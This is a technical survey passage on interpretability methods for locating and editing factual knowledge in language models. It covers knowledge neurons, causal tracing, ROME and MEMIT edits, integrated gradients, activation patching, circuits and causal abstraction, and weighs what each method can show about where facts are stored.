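Even if a neuron does help to hold a fact, it may not be the only one. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for what they call degenerate knowledge neurons in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT. Let $P(N)$ be the probability of the correct answer with all of a fact's knowledge neurons active. Two neurons $a$ and $b$ form a degenerate pair if

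$$P(N) - P(N \setminus \{a\}) \le T_{\text{low}}, \qquad P(N) - P(N \setminus \{b\}) \le T_{\text{low}}, \qquad P(N) - P(N \setminus \{a,b\}) > T_{\text{high}}$$

Here $N \setminus \{a\}$ means the same neurons with $a$ suppressed. Suppressing either neuron alone has little effect, but suppressing both has a large effect. Each may also be involved in other facts, so the two are not simply spare copies. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) extends the idea to groups of neurons, where activating any one group is enough to express the fact and suppressing all the groups removes it.

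This kind of search misses pairs of neurons that compensate perfectly for each other, because it begins with neurons that already have high IG scores. Changing either neuron in such a pair alone has no effect, so both score zero. The search can find only pairs in which each neuron still has some effect on its own. The 2023 paper replaces the zero baseline with activations from a run with one word of the prompt missing, but the same problem arises if the other neuron can also compensate for that change.

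Redundancy also makes it harder to say where a fact is stored. If either of two sets of components is enough for the model to recall the fact, neither can be called the single place where it is stored. If removing one set doesn't erase the fact, that doesn't show that the set held nothing.

### Writing a new fact into the weights

Meng and colleagues went from causal tracing to storage by editing. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP module as a memory that turns keys into values. The key $k_*$ is the pattern of neuron activations at the last subject token, averaged over several short texts that end with the subject's name. The value $v_*$ is an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME changes the matrix to

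$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ records how neuron activations vary together in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For another key $k$, the output changes in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$, which is close to zero for most unrelated subjects. For a single fact, MEMIT differs only in spreading this update over several layers.

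Meng and colleagues reasoned that if tracing had found where GPT-2 XL stores its facts, edits there should work best. They tried ROME at many layers and tokens and, as they predicted, edits worked best at the last subject token. The new fact carried over to other wordings most reliably at layer 18, close to the MLP tracing peak around layer 17. Because tracing measures effects during a run and editing changes the weights, many readers took the agreement as proof that tracing had located the stored facts.

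They also compared ROME with Dai and colleagues' way of editing, on 7,500 false facts:

| Editor, GPT-2 XL | New answer beats old (%) | Same, reworded (%) | Similar subjects keep their answers (%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

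The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three. Editing through knowledge neurons barely improved on the unedited model. The two editors differ in how they write as well as where, so this result doesn't show that IG chose a worse location than causal tracing. ROME searches for a value that produces the new answer, while the knowledge neuron method adds a fixed multiple of a word vector. A fair comparison of locations would use the same editor at both, as Chun and Hur later did.

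ROME's edits are narrower than the table suggests. When Niu and colleagues changed the capital of Canada to Rome, the edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Rome is" with "the capital of Italy". When they replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person to see about a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that these associations run in one direction, so changing a fact both ways takes two edits. Whether a one-way association counts as "knowledge" depends partly on the definition. But if the model can still produce the old fact in reverse, that fact was not stored only in the edited weights.

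### Does tracing predict where edits work?

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether the trace for a particular fact predicts how well an edit of that fact will work at a given layer. They used GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights, and 652 facts that it could complete correctly. For each fact, they restored five neighbouring MLP outputs at a time, recorded the fraction of the lost probability that came back, and took the highest value over all tokens. They then edited the fact with ROME at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, one at a time, and measured

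$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised it as far as possible.

At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most layers it was close to zero. In linear regressions fitted to all the edits together, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the explained variance only to 94.8%.

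However, ROME succeeds so consistently that there is little variance for the trace to explain. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, layer 28, so much of the variance explained by layer must come from the difference between layer 28 and the rest. How well the edit carries over to rewordings is therefore a useful check. Layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in that measure, which left much more for the trace to explain, but adding the trace raised the figure to just 30.3%.

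Perhaps inserting a false fact is the wrong kind of edit to compare with causal tracing. Hase and colleagues tried four others that resemble it more closely in one way or another. They ran each with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, on one layer and on five. The table uses their example "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

| Editing task | Aim | ROME: variance explained by layer | ROME: layer and trace | Largest gain from the trace, any editor |
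|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" likely | 94.7% | 94.8% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make the answer from the noised run likely | 29.4% | 31.0% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 85.7% | 85.8% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 88.0% | 88.0% | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely although the subject is noised | 42.2% | 42.5% | 3.2 points |

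Causal tracing hardly helped with erasing or strengthening a fact, the edits that ought to benefit most from knowing where the model stores it. It helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same noised input as causal tracing and has the same target answer. Even for fact forcing, Hase and colleagues advise ignoring the trace and editing an early or middle layer.

The result held with a second dataset, GPT-2 XL, wider tracing windows, and tracing effects taken only at the last subject token. Setting MLP outputs to zero in the clean run instead of restoring them also gave the same result, so it does not depend on using a denoising test. For the 74 facts with traces concentrated in a few layers, the trace added only 0.2 points to the variance that layer alone explained.

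This result is compatible with the agreement that Meng and colleagues reported. On average, early and middle layers may have strong traces and also be good places to edit, even if the trace for a single fact doesn't help choose where to edit that fact. Even the averages don't always agree. Park and Jo edited two diffusion models and found a weak match in one of them.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that editing at one fixed layer usually works nearly as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. On a set of biographical facts in GPT-2 XL, average rewrite accuracy was 0.89 with the best layer for each fact, 0.83 with the best fixed layer and 0.69 with the layer chosen by causal tracing. Their method uses gradients for both the old and the new answer to find a good fixed layer without trial edits, and they report better editing than with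 causal tracing. The method estimates where a change would be effective, which is what editing requires, so its success doesn't show that gradients can find where facts are stored.

The layer where a causal trace peaks also changes with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring localisation and editing, traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with a sentence about iconic structures. For the Space Needle, two wordings gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, and the peak of a single trace can be noisy. But the weights did not change between prompts, so the peak cannot directly show where they store the fact.

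### Why a working edit is weak evidence of storage

Researchers still use editing as evidence about storage. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), which constructs MLP modules that store facts, describes studies of probing and editing as "strong empirical evidence" that language models keep facts in these modules. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, uses causal tracing to choose six neighbouring layers and treats a concentrated trace as a sign of "highly localized factual storage". It also reports that the trace's peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. This training may have moved the facts or only changed how the model uses them.

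The argument from editing to storage has three steps:

1. Changing the weights at a site replaces the model's old answer with a new one.
2. Such a change can work only if those weights held the old fact.
3. Therefore those weights held the old fact.

The second step is false in a network whose layers add to a running sum. Suppose that layer 10 adds 5 to the logit of "Seattle" whenever the subject is the Space Needle, and that no other layer contributes to the answer. An editor then changes layer 20 so that it adds 8 to the logit of "Paris" for the same subject. The model now answers "Paris" for every wording in which layer 20 detects the subject, and its answers about other buildings stay the same. The edit passes all the usual tests, yet layer 10 still adds 5 to "Seattle", and undoing the edit restores the old answer. Causal tracing on the original model would correctly identify layer 10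 but would not help predict that layer 20 was a good place to edit.

ROME can work in this way. It searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the whole model produce the new answer, whatever the other layers contribute, and the search doesn't require the chosen layer to have held the old one. If a successful edit proved that the edited layer had stored the fact, GPT-J would have to store nearly every fact in nearly every layer that Hase and colleagues tested. They suggest instead that many layers *could* store a fact and that some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact equally well. On that view, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that it held the fact before the edit.

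A failed edit also does not show that the site lacks the fact. The edit may be too weak, as it may be with the fixed word vectors that the knowledge neuron method uses, or a second set of neurons may still supply the old answer.

A successful ROME edit is still good evidence that later layers read information about the subject from the hidden state at the subject's last token. ROME worked better there than at other tokens, and Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing helped to reveal the role of this position. But this evidence is about how information passes through the model during a run. Either the edited MLP module or an earlier one may have written the original fact into that state.

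Edits can also serve as probes, and the results show the same limit. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited facts in Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT, for example moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome. They then used a trained stand-in for the MLP modules, which breaks their activity into interpretable features, to see which features appeared or disappeared. Over 24 edits, they tested the top-ranked 5% of these features by changing them in the unedited model. The features that had appeared raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, against 5.90 for an equal number chosen only for their influence on that answer. The features that had disappeared lowered the old answer's logit by 42.4, against 41.3 for those chosen by influence. After the researchers filtered out changes that the edit also caused for unrelated subjects, the features chosen by influence did better, at 35.3 against 24.8. The edit helped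 identify what produces the new answer, but was no better than an ordinary influence ranking at finding what had produced the old one.

### Editing along a circuit

Some recent work looks for a circuit instead of a single site. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use EAP-IG, which finds a circuit by averaging gradients over blended prompts, to choose what to edit. They want a model to use an edited fact in longer chains of reasoning. After learning someone's new nationality, for instance, a model may still name the old country's head of state when asked who leads that person's country.

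Their method, MCircKE, starts from a question that needs several facts, such as the head of state of the country of which Fernando Santos is a citizen. The corrupted version asks the same about Lionel Messi. They keep the highest-scoring edges, 10,000 of them in GPT-2 XL, and train small added matrices only in the modules that those edges connect. The training data contains just the single edited fact. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL then answered correctly:

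| Method | Questions needing several facts (%) | The edited fact alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 8.5 | 46.8 |
| ROME | 12.5 | 61.5 |
| Added matrices throughout the model | 25.6 | 52.9 |
| CaKE | 40.5 | 76.7 |
| MCircKE | 49.0 | 73.9 |

CaKE, the strongest earlier method, trains the model on extra questions that use the new fact. In GPT-J, the lead over CaKE on the longer questions was smaller (59.3% against 56.3%).

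The third row is the most useful comparison because it uses the same kind of training without restricting it to a circuit. Choosing modules with EAP-IG almost doubled accuracy on the longer questions, so here a gradient-based map was useful for choosing what to edit. Zhao and colleagues built the circuits from questions of the same type as those in the test, an advantage that ROME's layer choice lacks.

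They describe the circuit as capturing both the storage of a fact and the routing of its consequences, but EAP-IG scores do not separate the two, so they can't show whether training rewrote the fact itself or changed how later modules use it. Their analysis of GPT-2 Large suggests that routing matters a great deal. For a two-fact question about the video game Crysis 2, the circuit included many middle- and late-layer components that were inactive when the model answered the second step alone. A circuit found using only single-fact prompts would not have included them.

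## What each method can and cannot explain

Meng and colleagues contrasted the "local features" that Integrated Gradients (IG) picks up with the "global logic" that causal tracing reveals. "Local" can mean that a method considers only a tiny change, only one prompt or only one component. IG and causal tracing differ less in these respects than the contrast suggests.

### Three senses of local

A plain gradient measures the effect of only a tiny change. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, call a gradient-based measure of causal effect local because it misses the effects of larger changes. IG isn't local in this sense, because its score depends on gradients along the whole path from the baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, therefore group it with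 methods that use the model's behaviour far from the case at hand. Causal tracing also measures the effect of a large change, but it makes that change in a single step.

A single causal trace is also local in another sense, because it concerns one prompt. Averaging traces over 1,000 facts gives a broader result, but researchers can average gradients or IG scores in the same way. An average also doesn't describe any particular run, and a minority of prompts can shape it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) try to make explanations of single inputs combine into a general one. They split the weights of a four-layer language model into small pieces. Training favours splits in which few pieces matter for each input and the output is preserved even when an adversary chooses which of the other pieces to remove. A piece that seems unimportant only because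 another compensates for it should fail this test.

The remaining sense concerns how much of the network a result describes.

| Method | Size of change | Prompts | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Tiny | One | Each site separately |
| IG | Whole distance from the baseline | One | One site, or a share for each site that moves |
| Single causal trace | Whole distance from corrupted to clean | One | One site or window |
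| Averaged causal traces | Whole distance from corrupted to clean | Many | One site or window |

Each of these scores combines everything that happens downstream of a site into a single total, so none of them shows the route from input to output. Linking high-scoring sites doesn't reliably give a route either, because one site can strongly affect a second, and the second can strongly affect the answer, while the first has almost no effect on the answer. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with a hiker who ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them. The hiker survives because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

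A search that keeps only components with an effect on the answer can miss earlier steps in the computation. When Marks and colleagues studied how the small model Pythia 70M continues numbered lists, they found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item, but their search found nothing leading into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the answer, and traced the feature back to features for increasing sequences in layer 2, number sequences in any order in layer 1, and individual numbers in layer 0.

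### Which question each method answers

| Question | Method | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How does the difference between two outputs divide among a layer's sites? | Joint IG, with one run as the baseline for the other | What happens if one site changes alone |
| What happens if a researcher restores this state? | Causal tracing | Whether the intact model needs the state |
| What happens if a researcher removes this state? | Corrupting or ablating it in the clean run | Whether another site made up for the loss |
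| Which route does the effect take? | Patching the connections between components, or freezing modules along the way | What the model computes along the route |

None of these methods alone shows what algorithm a component runs or what its activation represents. For example, in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and set them to zero at the last prompt token. This lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result carried over to rewordings and new questions, so the neurons looked like a group that handles capitals.

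But when Yavuz gave the neurons their values from questions about other capitals, the model's preference hardly changed. The neurons' activations were nearly constant, typically varying by 0.12 around a size of 2.53. The model relied on this constant signal, but there was no evidence that the signal carried information about Paris. IG would show the same pattern because of completeness. The 12 neurons' scores would add up to the full 27% drop if the neurons moved together from zero, but to almost nothing if they started from another question's activations.

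### Do interventions explain while gradients only describe?

Many researchers trust patching more than gradients, and the reasoning behind this preference can be set out as follows:

1. Explaining why the model answered "Seattle" means identifying what would have changed the answer.
2. Patching identifies this, because it changes an internal state and records the result.
3. A gradient changes nothing and only describes the model at its current state.
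4. Patching therefore explains the answer, while gradients only describe the model.

The view of explanation in the first line is common in this field. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts a version of it, in which an explanation identifies what makes a difference, shows what would have happened otherwise, and allows some control.

The claim about gradients is weaker. Sarpong and Commey defend a similar claim, that gradient-based scores measure association and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Their warning is fair for features of the outside world. The gradient for income in a loan model shows how the output responds to the number in the income field, but a real pay rise might also change the applicant's debts. This problem does not arise inside a language model, because the researcher knows every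 computation between a hidden state and the output. The gradient there, like the IG score built from it, describes the effects of tiny interventions.

The claim about patching also needs qualifying, because a patch can put the model into a state it never enters on its own. Mueller cites the example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Setting each activation to its mean moves the pair to the centre, where no input would put them. Copying a value from a real prompt avoids this at the patched site, but that value may still be combined with activations it would never normally occur with, as it is in causal tracing.

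Researchers disagree about how much it matters if an intervention activates pathways that are dormant in normal use. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) describe a dispute in which critics of one method objected that its interventions could do this. The method's defenders replied that its explanations still help people predict and control the model. Both sides may be right, since people can control a model without knowing how it usually works.

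A patch measures the effect of a large change directly, while a single gradient estimates that effect by extrapolation. This is a good reason to check gradients with patches, but not to call patches causal and gradients descriptive. It also doesn't count against Integrated Gradients when it uses the same endpoints and setting as the patch.

### What a complete attribution cannot show

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including IG. They asked whether a feature's score can reveal how the output behaves when that feature changes within a chosen range around its actual value, for example whether the output rises or falls. They showed that for any behaviour in that range and any score, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with both. A test that uses only the score to choose between two behaviours therefore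 satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the probability that the test correctly identifies one behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability that it correctly identifies the other. Each is calculated for the model on which the test is least likely to identify that behaviour correctly. Guessing by coin flip gives ½ for both.

A function of one input shows how this happens. With a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, the functions $x$ and $3x - 2x^2$ both go from 0 to 1, so completeness gives the input an IG score of 1 in both cases. Patching the input from 0 to 1 also has an effect of 1 for both functions. Yet increasing $x$ slightly beyond 1 raises the first function and lowers the second, as their gradients at that point, 1 and −1, show. The theorem is therefore a reason to avoid inferring the effect of a small change from the effect of a large one,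 and it doesn't favor causal tracing over IG.

Trained networks may be better behaved than the theorem's worst case. In experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, however, IG came close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler local methods, including plain gradients, did much better on some of the tabular data but not on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model directly at many nearby points. For a model with ten features and limited steepness, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a small dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

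In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks' weights to test whether attribution maps for images would change. A map that stays the same cannot show what the network learned. Sarpong and Commey still list failures of such sanity checks among the common problems of attribution methods. The same check would be easy to run on IG maps of factual recall.

### Redundant causes and rival explanations

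Removing one component at a time misses causes that are each sufficient on their own, as in the toy network where either mediator could produce the answer. Mueller calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from preemption, in which a backup acts only when the main cause is missing. Preemption is easier to detect, because a researcher can remove the component already found and search again. Mueller acknowledges that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model, where contributions more often add up and can therefore be detected by removing one component at a time.

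Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause that isn't redundant. Urbaniak and colleagues imagine a bank that checks men's credit and rejects everyone else outright. It turns down Alice, a woman with bad credit. If she were a man, the bank would check her credit and still reject her, and better credit alone wouldn't help her either. Her gender was still the reason. If we change it while holding fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check, the decision changes. The 2022 test with frozen MLP modules similarly holds part of a run fixed while changing something else.

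Even an exhaustive search may find more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried every subnetwork and found 85 that performed the task perfectly. On average, the neurons in each of these could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 different ways.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar problem in GPT-2. On the task with John and Mary, they looked for a small set of edges that was enough to choose the right name when every other edge was set to zero. They then looked for a second set, penalizing reuse of edges from the first. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, yet GPT-2 got every answer right with either set alone. Removing either set from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, so the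 full model was using both. They conclude that such alternatives coexist in normal operation. That may be so, but the perfect scores came from a network with about 96% of its edges set to zero, so they are stronger evidence of what parts of GPT-2 can do than of what it usually does.

Causal tracing can show that restoring a state brings back "Seattle", but this can be true of many sites at once. Neither a bright region on a tracing map nor a high IG score establishes that a site is the mechanism that recalls the fact, because that claim implies there is only one.

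### Causal abstraction

To find out what a hidden state represents, a researcher needs a hypothesis about the algorithm that the model runs. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing such hypotheses. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, links each of its variables to a part of the network, and checks that changing the part has the same consequences as changing the variable. Geiger and colleagues express the requirement as

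$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The matching intervention on the algorithm is $\omega(i)$, and $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. In a large model, the match is at best approximate. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes measuring the match by swapping activations between prompts and counting how often the network and the algorithm respond the same way.

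The state at "le" after layer 15 might identify the Space Needle, or it might record only the building's city. Restoring the state could bring back "Seattle" in either case, so causal tracing can't decide between these hypotheses. A researcher could instead copy the state at the last subject token of a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into "The Space Needle opened in the year". The answer should change from 1962 to 1889 if the state identifies the building, but stay the same if it records only the city.

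*Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats the mediation analysis behind causal tracing as a simple case of causal abstraction, with a chain of three variables: input, internal state and output. This chain doesn't specify what the internal state means. A variable may also be spread over several units. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues describe, one hidden unit is positive when the first of two inputs is larger, and another is positive when the second is larger. The inputs are equal exactly when the two units are equal, so confirming that the inputs are equal requires both units.

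The weak point of causal abstraction is the translation $\tau$. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complex. With flexible translations, they matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for the John and Mary task, with 100% agreement. Most researchers prevent this by allowing only linear translations, but there is growing evidence that models do not encode everything linearly. Causal abstraction gets closer to explaining what a component does than either IG or causal tracing, but it requires an assumption about how models encode information, which the researcher has to defend just as an IG user has to defend a baseline.

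### Choosing a method for a practical question

Small models often stop too early on questions that need two steps. Asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model should answer "Scar" but may answer "Simba", the main character. To investigate this error, one might ask which neurons can change the answer from one to the other. Yavuz studied this and similar questions in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights.

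The logit difference between "Scar" and "Simba" is a suitable output measure, because the question concerns a choice between these answers. The replacement activations can come from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". Zero would be a poorer choice, because it could pick out neurons with a constant signal, as it did for the capitals. A model has too many neurons to patch each one conveniently, so the search starts with gradients:

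1. Use attribution patching to estimate each neuron's effect, and rank the neurons by the result.
2. Patch the top 300 one at a time. Keep the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect, so that neurons that are weak alone still have a chance.
3. Patch all 12 together and compare the result with patching 12 random neurons from the same layers.
4. Patch every one of the 4,096 subsets of the 12 to see how many neurons are enough.
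5. Repeat the patch with activations from an unrelated question, and try the same neurons on rewordings and on other questions.

Patching the 12 neurons reversed the model's preference in 28 of 32 cases across the three models, while patching random neurons never did. For the *Lion King* question, between four and eight neurons were enough, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the preference. Patching in activations from an unrelated question also removed 85% to 92% of the logit difference in the median case, so part of the effect came from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba". The ranking of the subsets stayed almost the same when the question was reworded, but the same neurons had little effect on other questions.

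These results show that changing a few particular neurons is enough to make the model stop at the first step on this question, and probably on rewordings of it. They don't justify calling the 12 neurons the mechanism for the second step, because smaller and sometimes separate groups have the same effect, and Yavuz tested only the last prompt token. They also don't show that the neurons store the fact that Scar is the killer. To correct the error in general, someone would have to repeat the search on many other questions and look for neurons that recur.
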